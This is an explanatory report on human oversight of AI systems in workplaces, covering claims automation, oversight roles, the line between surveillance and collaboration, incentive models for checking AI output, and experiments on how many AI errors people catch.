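# Human oversight of AI at work: effects on worker autonomy, error detection and productivity

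## What does it mean to oversee AI at work, and who is watching whom?

Human oversight of AI means that someone with the authority to correct, override or stop an AI system monitors it while it is in use. Pilots and plant operators have supervised automatic systems this way for decades. The practice has since reached office work, where AI systems draft decisions and employers assign staff to check the drafts. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Employers also collect records of how their staff work, including how they use AI. Collecting these records is surveillance when the purpose is to let someone else judge or control the worker. Oversight and surveillance often run on the same software, and sometimes use the same data.

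### One claims office, three relations

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how the insurer has used seven AI agents since July 2025 to handle Australian customers' claims for food spoiled when storms cut the power. These claims are usually for less than 500 Australian dollars. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps by itself while a person supervises or reviews, whereas an AI assistant only makes suggestions, which the worker adopts, changes or ignores. At Allianz, a planning agent starts the process and a security agent monitors the data. Three other agents check that the policy covers spoiled food, that bad weather occurred at the relevant place and time, and that the claim shows no sign of fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum, and an audit agent summarises the other agents' decisions. A claims handler then reads the summary and decides whether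 to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from the customer's filing to that final review.

An employer can monitor how the worker who oversees an AI uses it. ControlUp's *AI Usage Monitoring* advertises a tool that shows which AI tools employees use, how often and for how long. The employer can then use the results in appraisals. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI but does not count the time they save with it.

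Software can also evaluate workers directly, even those who don't use AI. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, describes scanners on a warehouse conveyor belt that tracked whether workers inspected hundreds of items an hour. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work in place of a manager, though a manager often still oversees the software. According to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, a third of managers already use AI for feedback. A manager who signs an appraisal that software drafted is in much the same position as the claims handler, except that the file is about an employee.

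A handler can oversee AI while being monitored by both an employer and scoring software. For example, a handler who refuses a payout that the AI agents proposed corrects the AI, and the refusal also creates a record that the employer can read and the software can count.

### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about oversight often use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them by what would happen without the person. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. Someone is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

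A system that pays an insurance claim only if the handler approves can look almost identical on screen to one that pays unless the handler objects within a minute. But when the handler goes to lunch, claims pile up in the first system, while the second pays them without review.

The Australian handler is in the loop, since Allianz never automates the payout decision on these claims. In the company's German pet insurance, software handled 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025 and passed uncertain cases to human experts, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Handing a case from the AI to a person is called escalation, and either the software or the person can start it. Staff can be at most on the loop for claims that nobody sees before payment.

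Being on the loop covers several arrangements, which Baum and Laux sort by when the person can act:

- In synchronous oversight the person can stop a particular decision before it takes effect. A handler who clears a batch of decisions each evening, before the office releases any of them, still counts.
- In asynchronous oversight the person looks back over decisions already in force and changes how the system will behave from then on. Allianz's management dashboards, which compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes, can serve this kind of review.
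- In anticipatory oversight the person sets limits before the system runs, such as a ceiling on the claims it may handle, and revises them in the light of results. A limit that nobody can revisit is simply part of the design.

Only synchronous oversight can help the individual customer whose claim the system got wrong. But Baum and Laux suspect that anticipatory oversight will matter more as AI agents become more common, because an agent may act too fast and too often for anyone to follow each step.

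### Why an approval step may supply no oversight

The gate is not necessarily safer than the switch, even though nothing happens without a person's approval. If a handler approves every proposed payout within two seconds, the office pays the same claims, including all the wrong ones, as it would if a timer approved them. Every payment requires the handler's click, but the click has no influence on which payments go out. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who approves without judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. Conversely, someone who watches attentively and rightly leaves every decision alone is overseeing the system, because they would have intervened if a decision had been bad.

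The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, borrows the term "quasi-automation" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) for decisions that people formally make under the influence of a system's recommendations. Where staff rely heavily on those recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as if it ran by itself and build real oversight around it.

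Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight proper is always a corrective role. They accept that one person can hold this role alongside another, though the two conflict. A claims handler who spots a wrong sum and refuses to pay it can still be overseeing, even though the office also relies on the handler's approval to keep the queue moving. Where no second person is available to watch, they recommend an independent reviewer further from the front line. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe such an arrangement in a hospital. A radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in the AI's accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining.

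Paying attention isn't enough to solve the problem either, because the Allianz handler works from a summary that another AI agent wrote. If the coverage agent misreads a policy and the audit agent repeats the mistake, even a handler who reads the summary carefully will approve the claim. Effective oversight depends on whether the handler can judge the claim independently, for instance by reading the policy itself. Allianz reports how fast its process runs but not how often handlers reject the agents' proposals. Even that rate would reveal little about how well handlers catch errors without a count of the errors in those proposals.

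### What an overseer needs

Effective oversight takes more than a human's presence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derives four requirements. The overseer needs causal power, meaning an available action that would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see that the harm is coming and which action would avert it. The overseer also needs self-control, the ability to decide on that action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, the will to do the job properly. The EDPS has collected real-world cases, several of which show what happens when one of these requirements is not met.

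Advisers in Poland's job centres had little causal power. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A forbidden override is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", which only seems to let a person make a difference, like a stop button that does not work.

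Police and judges in the Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. They had full authority but lacked epistemic access, so they could not tell when to use that authority. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores, and some followed them without critical evaluation.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is an example of missing self-control. The safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Sterz and colleagues count it as a loss of self-control when a job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off, though the boundary between this and having the wrong intentions is blurred. American accident investigators also faulted Uber's system for failing to guard against distraction. The classification affects the remedy, since urging people to pay attention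 does little if the task is too monotonous for anyone to stay alert.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how oversight can fail because of the overseers' intentions. From 2016 to 2019, it compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. They had the power to stop wrongful ones and, according to the EDPS, understood enough to do so. But management set targets for the number of notices issued, and many employees let notices through without proper review.

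In Poland, the Basque Country and Australia, the organisations were largely at fault. Managers forbade overrides, nobody provided training, or targets rewarded the wrong thing, so telling individual overseers to be more vigilant would have changed little.

A person can meet all four requirements and still miss a subtle error. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given workplace. Gaube and colleagues prefer to judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The requirements are therefore most useful for diagnosis, because if one is plainly absent, there is little point in waiting for results.

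### Telling surveillance from collaboration

Oversight is collaborative when the worker has the information, time and authority to change the AI's output, and when the records are used to improve the work. Employers seldom say that they are conducting surveillance, so distinguishing it from collaborative oversight requires criteria that an outsider could check.

| What to check | Sign of collaborative oversight | Sign of surveillance |
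|---|---|---|
| Who sees the record? | The worker, and the people who maintain the AI | Managers or outside firms, and perhaps not the worker |
| What is it for? | Finding faults in the AI or the procedure | Rating, ranking or disciplining the worker |
| Can the worker change the result? | Yes, and without penalty | Only on paper, or at a price |
| Does the worker learn what a correction did? | Yes, the outcome comes back | No, the record travels one way |

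The purpose of a record helps determine whether it is surveillance. Bussewitz describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, who often needed an interpreter to advise patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes. Her employer tracked the number and length of her appointments, and managers told her to spend less time with patients. The same figures could have supported a request for more interpreters, but managers used them to control her pace, which made the tracking surveillance.

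A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, alleges that employees were punished for departing from an algorithm's predictions. The insurer's subsidiary NaviHealth uses the algorithm to predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. If this is true, the record of each override became evidence against the employee who made it. The company told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the algorithm for coverage decisions and that the suit has no merit. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, that the tool serves only as a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel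 Discovery Responses* (2026) shows that the two sides were still disputing in February 2026 which documents the company must produce.

Work can also fall short of collaboration when nobody is spying on the workers. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors had a good deal of freedom in the task, and nobody used the record against them. But the record did not come back to them either, and they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered.

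The signs in the table can conflict, partly because the same log can serve both collaborative oversight and surveillance. Allianz and the AI company Anthropic are developing systems that, according to Allianz, log every decision with its rationale and data source. A line in such a log might record the sum the AI proposed, the sum the handler approved, the handler's reason and the seconds it took. An employer could start with collaborative oversight, sending these records to the engineers who maintain the payout agent, who then tell the handler what they changed. It could then drift into surveillance by sorting the same records by employee and sending them to whoever decides on bonuses.

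The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) shows how closely measuring human oversight can resemble monitoring workers. It recommends that organisations record and analyse every override, track how often overrides occur, and measure operators' reaction times. It also recommends planting simulated faults and documenting how quickly and accurately each operator responds. A suspicious employee could read this as a plan for surveillance, but the checklist also calls for a right to halt the whole system without reprisal, a maximum workload per shift, and reviews that look for the cause of a failure rather than someone to blame. Without those protections, an employer could use the same measurements for surveillance.

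An employer can't solve the problem by keeping no records either, because then nobody could discover a handler who approves everything in two seconds. But Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they expect to have trouble justifying the override. The log would then show few overrides, and a manager might take this as proof that the AI was performing well.

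### Autonomy, reliance, performance and productivity

Whether oversight "works" depends on several outcomes. Job autonomy is a worker's control over the methods, timing and decisions in their job. It is one of five characteristics of good work in SMART, a model from organisational psychology that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) applies to overseers. Performance is the quality of the work, and productivity is the amount of acceptable work produced per hour of labour. Verification is the effort a worker spends checking an AI output before using it.

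Over-reliance is accepting AI output that the worker should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting output that the worker should have accepted. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer notices, and a false alarm is a correct output that the overseer treats as wrong.

An invented example shows how these measures can diverge. Suppose the AI proposes decisions on 100 claims and gets 90 right. One handler spends a minute on each claim and approves everything, making 90 correct decisions in 100 minutes, or 54 an hour, with a detection rate of zero. A colleague spends four minutes on each claim, catches eight of the ten errors, and wrongly overturns three of the 90 correct proposals. The colleague makes 95 correct decisions in 400 minutes, or about 14 an hour. Performance is five percentage points higher than the first handler's, but productivity is almost three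 quarters lower. The colleague also over-relied on the AI twice and under-relied on it three times. An instruction to be more suspicious might well reduce the over-reliance but cause more false alarms.

Workers' autonomy and the quality of their decisions can change in opposite directions. If the employer orders handlers to spend four minutes on every claim, their decisions may improve, but they lose control over their own timing. If the employer lets them choose how long to spend, they gain autonomy, and some will use it to check less. The employer could use a log of the seconds spent on each claim to enforce the four minutes, or just as easily to push handlers back towards one minute.

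In the example, each additional correct decision takes an hour of labour. That hour is probably not worth spending on a refrigerator of spoiled food, but it plainly is for a patient about to lose a nursing-home bed. However, the worker who has to decide how carefully to look may not be the person who is harmed by the error or who pays for the hour.

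## When does it pay a worker to check what AI produces?

Checking an AI's output takes a worker time and attention on every task, but it changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake that the worker finds and repairs. As the AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so a worker who weighs effort against reward may sensibly check less. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of that decision. These models can show what follows if workers respond to incentives, and how large the incentives to check would have to be, but not how people actually behave at work.

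### Doing the task, checking it or trusting the AI

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) describe a worker who chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort put into checking its output. Both run from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error discards the AI's output and does the task by hand.

The task can come out right because the worker did it properly by hand, because the AI got it right, or because the AI got it wrong and the worker noticed and then redid it correctly. The probability of success adds up these cases:

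P = (1 − d)·w + d·a + d·(1 − a)·φ(s)·w

Here w is the worker's accuracy when working alone, a is the AI's accuracy, and φ(s) is the detection rate at effort s. With no effort, the worker detects nothing. Each additional unit of effort raises the detection rate by less than the one before, because the worker finds the obvious errors first.

The worker's expected cost is

K = (1 − d)·C + d·[V(s) + (1 − a)·φ(s)·C]

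where C is the cost of doing the task by hand and V(s) is the cost of checking. The AI's own running cost is small enough to leave out. The worker pays V(s) on every task handed over, and pays C on top whenever a check finds an error.

The worker then maximises U = b·P − ℓ·(1 − P) − K, where b is the benefit from a success and ℓ is the loss from a failure. Turning a failure into a success gains b and avoids ℓ, so the worker's stake is B = b + ℓ. The employer's utility has the same form, but the employer usually has a larger stake and counts only a fraction ξ of K, because it doesn't bear all of the worker's effort.

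What the worker gains from checking, after paying for it, is the verification surplus:

Φ(s) = (1 − a)·(B·w − C)·φ(s) − V(s)

Checking pays off only if the AI has made an error and the worker notices it. Repairing the error is then worth B·w − C, where B is the stake, w is the chance that the worker gets the task right, and C is the cost of redoing it. The expected benefit of checking is this value multiplied by the chance that the AI erred and the chance that the worker notices. As the AI's accuracy approaches 100%, the expected benefit shrinks towards zero, but the cost of checking stays the same.

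### Why behaviour can jump

At any given level of checking effort, each task handed to the AI brings the worker the same expected gain or loss. If handing over one task is worthwhile, so is handing over all of them. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything and checks it, or delegates everything without checking.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who has a stake of 14 and gets 75% of tasks right, and an AI that gets 65% right. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 in expectation. A worker who is bad at spotting errors will do the job by hand if the effort is below 1.4 and hand everything to the AI if it is above. At the point where the worker switches, an employer with a stake of 26 loses 2.6 in expectation and, if it gives worker effort a weight of 0.3, gains only 0.42 from the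 effort saved.

A better AI can cause the same switch. Suppose a worker is poor at checking, and the effort of doing the job by hand counts as a loss of 1. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker does the job by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the drop in success from delegating without checking counts as a loss of only 0.7, so the worker delegates and success falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find this pattern among workers who are quick at the job but weak at verification.

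A small improvement in checking skill can also lower a rational worker's success rate. Suppose manual work again costs 1 and the AI is 65% accurate. If the worker's verification skill is just below about 0.35, on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, the worker does everything by hand. Just above that point, the worker delegates everything, checks with an effort of 0.75 and catches 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%.

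How sharp these jumps are depends on the model's assumptions. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows as workers rely heavily on the AI, some workers delegate only part of their work and the transition becomes smooth. Even in the basic model, workers move gradually from careful checking to blind delegation.

### How checking fades as the AI improves

Now take a worker for whom doing the task by hand costs 2.5, keep the stake of 14 and the accuracy of 75%, and let checking cost exactly s. The detection rate is 1 − 1/(1 + 2s), which belongs to the most skilled checker on the paper's scale. A repair is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The worker raises s until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, which happens when

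(1 + 2s)² = 16·(1 − a)

For an employer with a stake of 26 and a cost weight of 0.3, the right-hand side is 125·(1 − a), with effort capped at 1.

| AI accuracy | Worker's best effort | Detection rate | Success | Effort the employer wants | Success at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 58% | 80.2% | 1.00 | 82.5% |
| 80% | 0.39 | 44% | 86.6% | 1.00 | 90.0% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 91.6% | 1.00 | 95.0% |
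| 95% | 0 | 0% | 95.0% | 0.75 | 97.3% |

Success rises in every row, so a manager who tracks only the quality of finished work will see steady improvement even as the worker checks less and eventually stops. This worker stops checking altogether once the AI is more than 93.75% accurate, and one with half the verification skill stops at 87.5%. Both then approve output unchecked, although the employer would want some checking up to 99.2%.

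The gap in success is never more than about three and a half percentage points, but it can be a large share of the failures that remain. The employer's preferred effort would prevent about an eighth of them at an AI accuracy of 65% and almost half at 95%.

Most of the gap comes from the low weight the employer puts on the worker's effort, so the worker isn't necessarily checking too little. If the employer counted that effort in full and kept its stake of 26, it would want an effort of only 0.15 at 95%, not 0.75. An employer that finds its staff careless may be asking for so much checking because the staff bear the effort.

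Closing the gap by raising the worker's stake would be expensive. To raise effort to 0.75 at 95% accuracy, the stake would have to rise from 14 to about 87, more than three times the employer's own stake in the task. If the employer can observe checking, it could reward it directly instead. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, which in this example only raises the accuracy at which checking stops from 93.75% to 95%. Reaching 0.75 would take a reward of about 0.87, close to the full cost of the effort. It would also require records of how each worker checks, which workers could easily experience as surveillance.

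### The price of vigilance

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, so an employer may drop human oversight even where people and AI together would produce the best results.

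Suppose checking an output costs the worker $1 of effort and always reveals any error in it. If the AI gets one output in ten wrong, the worker has to check ten outputs, on average, to find one error, so checking pays only if the bonus for each error found exceeds $10. If the AI gets one output in a thousand wrong, the bonus has to exceed $1,000.

An employer that offers a $1,000 bonus for each AI error caught would pay it about once in 1,000 tasks, or about $1 a task. Checking becomes far more expensive to reward when the employer can see only whether the finished work is right. It then has to pay for correct output, including the 999 tasks in 1,000 that the AI got right anyway. Checking raises the worker's chance of being paid by just 0.1 percentage points, so the payment must again exceed $1,000, but the employer now owes it on nearly every task. If an undetected error does $5,000 of damage,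 each $1 check prevents $5 of expected harm, yet no sensible employer would pay more than $1,000 a task for it.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Cutting errors from 10% to 0.1% raises this minimum a hundredfold. The minimum also rises under more elaborate rules that base pay only on whether finished work is correct, such as random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with colleagues' answers. But the minimum proven for these rules grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so the same cut in errors would triple it. Actual costs may be well above these theoretical minimums, but the difference between them means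 a well-designed contract could be much cheaper than a simple one.

The result also depends on what the employer can do. Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't fall below zero. A $1,000 fine for each missed error would motivate the worker in the example just as well as the bonus, though few people would sign such a contract. The threat of dismissal works a little like a fine. Paying for corrections instead of correct output also avoids the hundredfold increase, but the employer must then keep the AI's original answer and establish that it was wrong.

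Another solution, the one Yin and colleagues recommend, is for the employer to plant errors. If the employer puts a deliberate mistake into 2% of outputs and pays workers only for catching those, a bonus of just over $50 per catch makes a $1 check worthwhile however good the AI is. This works only if workers can't tell the planted mistakes from ordinary output.

An employer that finds none of this practical has three other options, according to the Wharton summary. It can delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Relying on the AI alone is often reasonable. If a mistake costs $50 and occurs once in 1,000 tasks, $1 checks cost far more than they save. The paradox matters where mistakes are rare and very costly.

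Workers also need less incentive to check when the AI fails in predictable places. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 tasks. If the errors could be anywhere, finding them all takes 1,000 checks. If they all fall within a recognisable group of 100 difficult tasks, it takes 100 checks, and the error rate within that group is 10% instead of 1%. At $1 per check, the bonus needed for each error found drops from $100 to $10. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon treats knowing when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing and fixing. An average accuracy figure is of little use to a worker deciding when to step in.

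### When the worker overrates the AI

The calculations so far assume that the worker knows how accurate the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, drop that assumption. Their worker has a fixed number of hours, H, to spread over many projects. Each project takes a setup time t₀ and a review time t, which the worker chooses. Longer reviews make each project more likely to succeed but leave time for fewer of them. The expected number of successes is

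H·(1 − e^(−A − t)) / (t₀ + t)

where A is the AI's strength on this kind of work. An AI with strength A succeeds by itself with probability 1 − e^(−A). Qi and Wang treat strength as the product of the system's scale, which a worker can roughly infer from its version or price, and a factor for how well scale translates into success on the task at hand. Workers misjudge that factor, so the error in their estimate grows as the system gets bigger.

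If the worker judges the AI's strength correctly, a stronger AI always raises output, because the worker spends less time on each review and uses the time saved to take on more projects. A worker who overrates the AI spends too little time on each review and takes on too many projects. The figures below come from applying the formula to a worker who needs four hours to set up each project and who may believe the AI is twice as strong as it is.

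| AI's success rate on its own | Successes per 100 hours, AI judged correctly | Successes per 100 hours, AI's strength judged double |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 39% | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| 55% | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| 80% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

In the third row, the overconfident worker thinks the AI succeeds 80% of the time and stops reviewing. This worker starts 25 projects in 100 hours, and 11 of them fail. Someone with an accurate view of the AI would start 20, and about three would fail. With the better AI, the overconfident worker has fewer successes than with a weaker AI or no AI. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. It occurs only in a middle range of AI strength, because once the AI is good enough that nobody should review its work, overrating it does no further harm.

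Workers who underrate the AI spend too long reviewing its work and take on too few projects. Their output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. The employer pays for the AI by the project, so it can sometimes make a higher profit from a slow, careful worker than from one who judges the AI correctly. Telling staff how good the AI is therefore helps most when they overrate it.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) derives a productivity paradox from different assumptions, letting either workers' skills or the AI's unreliability change with how people use the AI. The possibility of such reversals is harder to dismiss because separate models produce similar ones, but this doesn't show how common they are.

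### Why experience may not correct the mistake

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, explain why a worker who overrates or underrates an AI may never find out. They model a supervisor, such as a doctor deciding on biopsies with a machine's advice, who learns whether the machine was right only if they act. A biopsy reveals whether the patient was ill. If the doctor sends the patient home without one, nobody finds out, and the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

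Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. A good machine flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 healthy patients. A doctor who follows it sees 45 hits and 95 false alarms, but doesn't count the 855 healthy patients it correctly cleared. A worse machine would flag 35 of the ill patients and 285 of the healthy ones. A single hit is therefore only slight evidence that the doctor has the good machine, while a single false alarm is strong evidence that the doctor has the bad one. A doctor who judges case by case loses faith in the good machine, even though it is the better of the two.

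The doctor then goes back to relying on personal judgement. The machine's advice now looks good on the patients the doctor chooses to biopsy, so the doctor's confidence in it recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the condition is rare enough, a supervisor with a superior machine never settles on whether to trust it. When the condition is common, the supervisor may end up permanently convinced that an inferior machine is superior, because many of its correct calls are visible while its misses stay hidden.

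ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, concludes that frequent overrides needn't come from a dislike of machines. That seems right, and it should make managers slower to blame staff for stubbornness. But the result depends on the assumption that the supervisor draws no conclusions from patients who were sent home. A doctor who counted alarms would notice 140 of them where the worse machine would have raised 320, and could learn a good deal from the difference.

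The same gap in feedback exists in an insurance office. Customers will probably complain if the office refuses a valid claim, but probably not if it pays them too much. A handler who looks closely at only a few of the AI's proposals learns little about the rest. In Qi and Wang's view, this selective feedback is one reason people keep misjudging AI. Another is that new AI systems arrive within months, often before people have learned what the old ones could do.

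### What the models leave out, and how to test them

The workers in these models check because of what it earns them, but many real workers check out of habit, out of pride in their work or because their profession expects it. Huang and colleagues' equations can include such motives as a private reward for checking. In the worked example, a worker whose pride offset 87% of the effort of checking would check a 95% accurate AI exactly as hard as the employer wants, with no bonus. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but a model that leaves out norms can't establish it.

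The models also leave out the limits of attention. In them, a worker who decides to look for errors finds them at a known rate, however dull the job. The Uber safety driver had a lot at stake and still stopped watching the road, which suggests that some lapses don't respond to incentives.

The basic model overstates the value of checking because it assumes that checkers never raise a false alarm. At an AI accuracy of 95%, the effort the employer wants raises the success rate by about two percentage points. That gain would disappear if the worker also mistook just under one in ten of the AI's correct outputs for errors and redid them at 75% accuracy. The model also assumes that the worker fixes the AI's errors as reliably as they do any other task, although the cases an AI gets wrong may well be hard for people too.

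The main testable prediction is that people put in less effort when the AI is likely to be right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people did this when shown confident AI predictions. These people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. Less effort therefore doesn't always mean more deference, and it is incomplete to describe workers as either checking the AI or obeying it.

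An experiment could also separate incentives from attention by raising the reward for catching errors while holding the AI's accuracy constant. If people catch more errors, incentives matter in the way the contracting paradox describes, but if they try harder and catch no more, the problem is the task itself. To test the scaling paradox, an employer could tell a random half of its staff how accurate the AI is on their own kind of work, and see whether those who had overrated it then produce more. De Véricourt and Gurkan's account implies that supervisors would learn how accurate the AI is sooner if someone showed them the outcomes of a sample of the cases they left alone.

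Fitting the models to a real workplace takes more data than employers usually have. Huang and colleagues fit them to data from one clinician who read 38 patients' chest X-rays with and without AI, and they infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. By their figures, the AI alone agreed with the experts on 14 cases and the clinician using AI agreed with them on 15, so the estimate depends on a single patient. They offer the exercise only as an illustration. A usable estimate would need many more cases with known answers, including cases where the AI was wrong and nobody noticed.

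## How many AI errors do people catch?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, people caught between about a tenth and four-fifths of AI errors, depending largely on the kind of error. The detection rate alone can be misleading, because someone who rejects every output catches every error. Researchers can account for this by using signal detection theory, which also measures how often people reject correct outputs.

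### Sensitivity and the threshold for raising an alarm

Rejecting an incorrect AI output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. The hit rate H is the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects.

Both rates depend on the overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell flawed work from sound work, and on their threshold, which is how much evidence of a problem they need before they raise an alarm. In the standard model, every output gives the overseer some impression of wrongness. These impressions form one bell curve for correct outputs and another, further up the scale, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the point where the overseer draws the line, measured from midway between the curves:

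d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to raise an alarm.

An overseer who catches 70% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. With the same sensitivity, a lower threshold for rejecting outputs would let them catch 90% of errors, but they would also reject 30% of correct outputs. With a threshold high enough that they rejected only 1% of correct outputs, they would catch just 30% of errors. Telling staff to be more vigilant may only lower their threshold, so that they catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. Catching more errors without more false alarms requires better information, more skill or an easier task.

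*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using this theory to study how people oversee AI, but the paper is conceptual and reports no detection rates. Its main addition is to extend the theory from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Counting the unfair decisions an overseer missed requires choosing a standard of fairness, and the same decision can be fair under one reasonable standard and unfair under another.

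### Why rare errors teach people to stop flagging

Suppose the overseer with the 70% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and 1,000 from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

| | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the batch | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 35 | 7 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 3 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
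| Share of alarms that are right | 27% | under 7% |

The overseer is equally good at the job in both batches, but about 14 out of every 15 alarms in the second are false. Each false alarm takes up time and perhaps lowers the overseer's standing with colleagues. After that experience, the overseer will want stronger evidence before raising another alarm.

Up to a point they would be right to. An overseer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should reject an output only if the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a correct one:

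[(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

p is the AI's error rate. When it falls from 5% to 1%, the first factor rises from 19 to 99, so the overseer should become more reluctant to flag unless a miss has also become about five times as harmful. If this overseer raises the threshold until they flag only 1% of correct outputs, the second batch produces about ten false alarms instead of 99, but seven of the ten errors now get through. The threshold may also rise further than the relative harm of misses and false alarms justifies, because overseers usually hear about the false alarms they raise but often don't hear about the errors they miss.

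### What recent experiments found

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on this task. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

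Workers caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Overall they judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure unread. Every worker saw the supposed AI's figures, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

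Checking an agent's work is harder to score, because the person has to both find the problem and get it fixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Of the misses for which they rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five in 79%.

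In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but often these extra checks could not have exposed the defect. For instance, they reran the example they had received or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a test without a refund would pass. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. The seven participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

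Experts can miss more than half of an AI's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. Experts who reviewed its output caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings, for a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They seldom revised their own ratings.

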